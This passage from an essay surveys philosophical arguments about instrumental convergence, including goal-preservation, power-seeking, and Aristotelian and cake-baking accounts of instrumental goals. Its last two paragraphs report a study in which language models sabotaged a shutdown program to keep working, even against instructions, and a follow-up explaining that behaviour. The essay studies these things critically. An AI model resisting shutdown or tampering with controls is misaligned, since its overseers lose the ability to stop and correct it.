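Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping later choices when decisions unfold over time. Suppose Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when she takes one. If there are five prizes and she knows what they are, today's has a 1/5 chance of being her favourite, so she will wait with probability 4/5. The traveller's choice between the coach and the train has the same structure. Gallow shows that the bias holds whether Sia sticks to a plan she made at the start or decides afresh at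 each step.

She is also biased towards keeping her desires, by a similar argument. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Changing them leads to one world, while keeping them lets her choose between two. If her feelings about all three worlds come from the same distribution, she will keep her desires two times in three.

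So Gallow finds support for only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping one's goals. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Self-improvement may even leave more to chance, because Sia can't be sure what she would choose if she were cleverer. Preferring more choices also isn't the same as wanting to survive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. He argues that, other things being equal, she will probably play the first round, because playing can lead to more choices.

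In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that creating a superintelligent machine would by default lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Gallow thinks the biases support this only weakly, partly because they make some acts more likely than others without making them likely. If you ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is more likely than 456,034, but you would still be foolish to bet on it. He also thinks it is unclear which way the biases point. People would resist an attempt to kill them in ways that might be hard to predict, and a world without them might present Sia with fewer choices.

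### Fetching the bicycle

A reader of Gallow's online draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, pointed out that his result about pairs of acts doesn't answer the main question when the acts are long plans. Two particular plans may be equally likely to suit Sia, even though most of the plans she might like best begin with the same step.

Suppose a woman has ten hours to travel along a straight road, and cares only about where she ends up. Walking at 3 miles an hour, she can get up to 30 miles away. If she spends the first hour fetching a bicycle, she can ride at 12 miles an hour for the remaining nine and get up to 108 miles away. If the place she most wants to reach is equally likely to be anywhere within 108 miles, she needs to fetch the bicycle in 72 per cent of cases. Yet she is as likely to prefer the destination of any particular walk as that of any particular ride.

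Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in such cases. More plans begin with the step that increases an agent's abilities, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias was stronger. The reader answered that we can imagine a fully predictable environment in which the agent still gains by improving its technology first. The bicycle example is such a case. I think the reader was right, and that comparing plans one at a time makes technology and resources look less useful than they are. But they aren't always worth having. If the bicycle took eight hours to fetch, the woman could cycle only 24 miles and would do better to walk.

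Other readers doubted that Sia's feelings about different worlds would be independent, since worlds that share many features will probably please her about equally. This similarity can make having more options less valuable. If the three towns beyond the junction were so alike that the traveller always valued them equally, the train would be the better choice only half the time. Gallow fairly asked critics of his assumptions which probabilities they would use instead. But they can't answer without assuming something about what Sia is likely to want, which everyone had agreed not to do.

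In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney concluded that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals, but that the claim may not help us much in predicting what an agent will do. We can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, a rail pass for the north of a country and one for the south are useful to different travellers, and neither gives its owner more power in any obvious sense, though a pass for the whole country gives her more than either. Tarsney therefore thought the claim was more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

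### What an imposed end requires

These arguments all concern what an agent would do if we knew almost nothing about its goals. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, starts instead from a goal that somebody has given a machine. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts, like beds, whose ends come from the people who make and use them. Once a machine has an end, it needs certain things to achieve it, by the same hypothetical necessity that Aristotle illustrated with the saw.

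Fourie argues that many instrumental goals arise in this way. If designers train a system to plan far ahead and then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources, even if nobody told it to. Other instrumental goals arise by accident, when a system's training, a user's request and the surroundings combine in a way no one foresaw. Aristotle's example of such an accident was a man who goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

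This account has the advantage of needing no assumptions about random desires. We can ask what a particular end requires in particular circumstances over a given length of time, and the answer may be modest. A machine that has to water a garden all summer needs water and a working pump, but it doesn't need the whole reservoir. It also has a choice of means, such as collecting rain, using the mains or asking its owner to fill a tank. So hypothetical necessity shows that a machine will need some resources, but not that it will seek as many as it can get.

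It isn't clear that the machine's being an artefact matters much, either. An oak needs water too, and Aristotle used hypothetical necessity to explain the parts of animals. The same reasoning applies whenever certain things are necessary for an end, wherever the end came from.

Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals rather than eliminate them as if they were bugs. This is sensible as a warning that such goals will keep appearing. But Fourie also suggests shortening how far ahead a system plans, so that it has less need to acquire resources or preserve itself. If the garden machine had to work for only an afternoon, a full tank would be enough, and it would not need to look for more water. Changing the end or the circumstances can therefore remove a particular instrumental goal.

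John Wentworth and David Lorell drew a more hopeful conclusion from the way means depend on ends. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), they imagined someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa. She now has the further goal of getting some, but she won't smash her eggs rushing to the shop, because she needs them for the cake. The rest of her plan limits how she pursues the cocoa. She has no such limits in pursuing the cake itself, and once she has baked it, she doesn't care what happens to the oven or any leftover eggs.

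They suggested that a machine whose goals were all limited in this way might be safer than one with an unlimited final goal. A baker who wants cocoa only for a cake will stop buying it when she has enough, so such a machine would at least avoid the mistake of the learning system that stayed at its instrumental goal forever. But the baker's plan gives her a reason to protect only what she needs for it. She has a reason to spare her own eggs, but not her neighbour's, unless she expects to borrow from him later. Similarly, the machine's safety for other people would depend on whether its plans required them, or required things that they need too.

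There is some evidence that language models adopt such means without being asked. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown program to keep working. Even when the instructions told them not to interfere, they did so in up to 97 per cent of trials. The rate varied greatly with the wording and placement of the instructions.

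Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already examined an earlier version of the experiment. They found that the models they tested stopped resisting shutdown when clearly told that allowing it took priority over finishing the problems. This suggests that those models were removing an obstacle to a task rather than trying to survive for its own sake. But an agent that Bostrom would worry about needn't value its own survival either, so the finding is less reassuring than it sounds. The task was also short and artificial, and the experiment doesn't show how often a model would resist shutdown in ordinary use.
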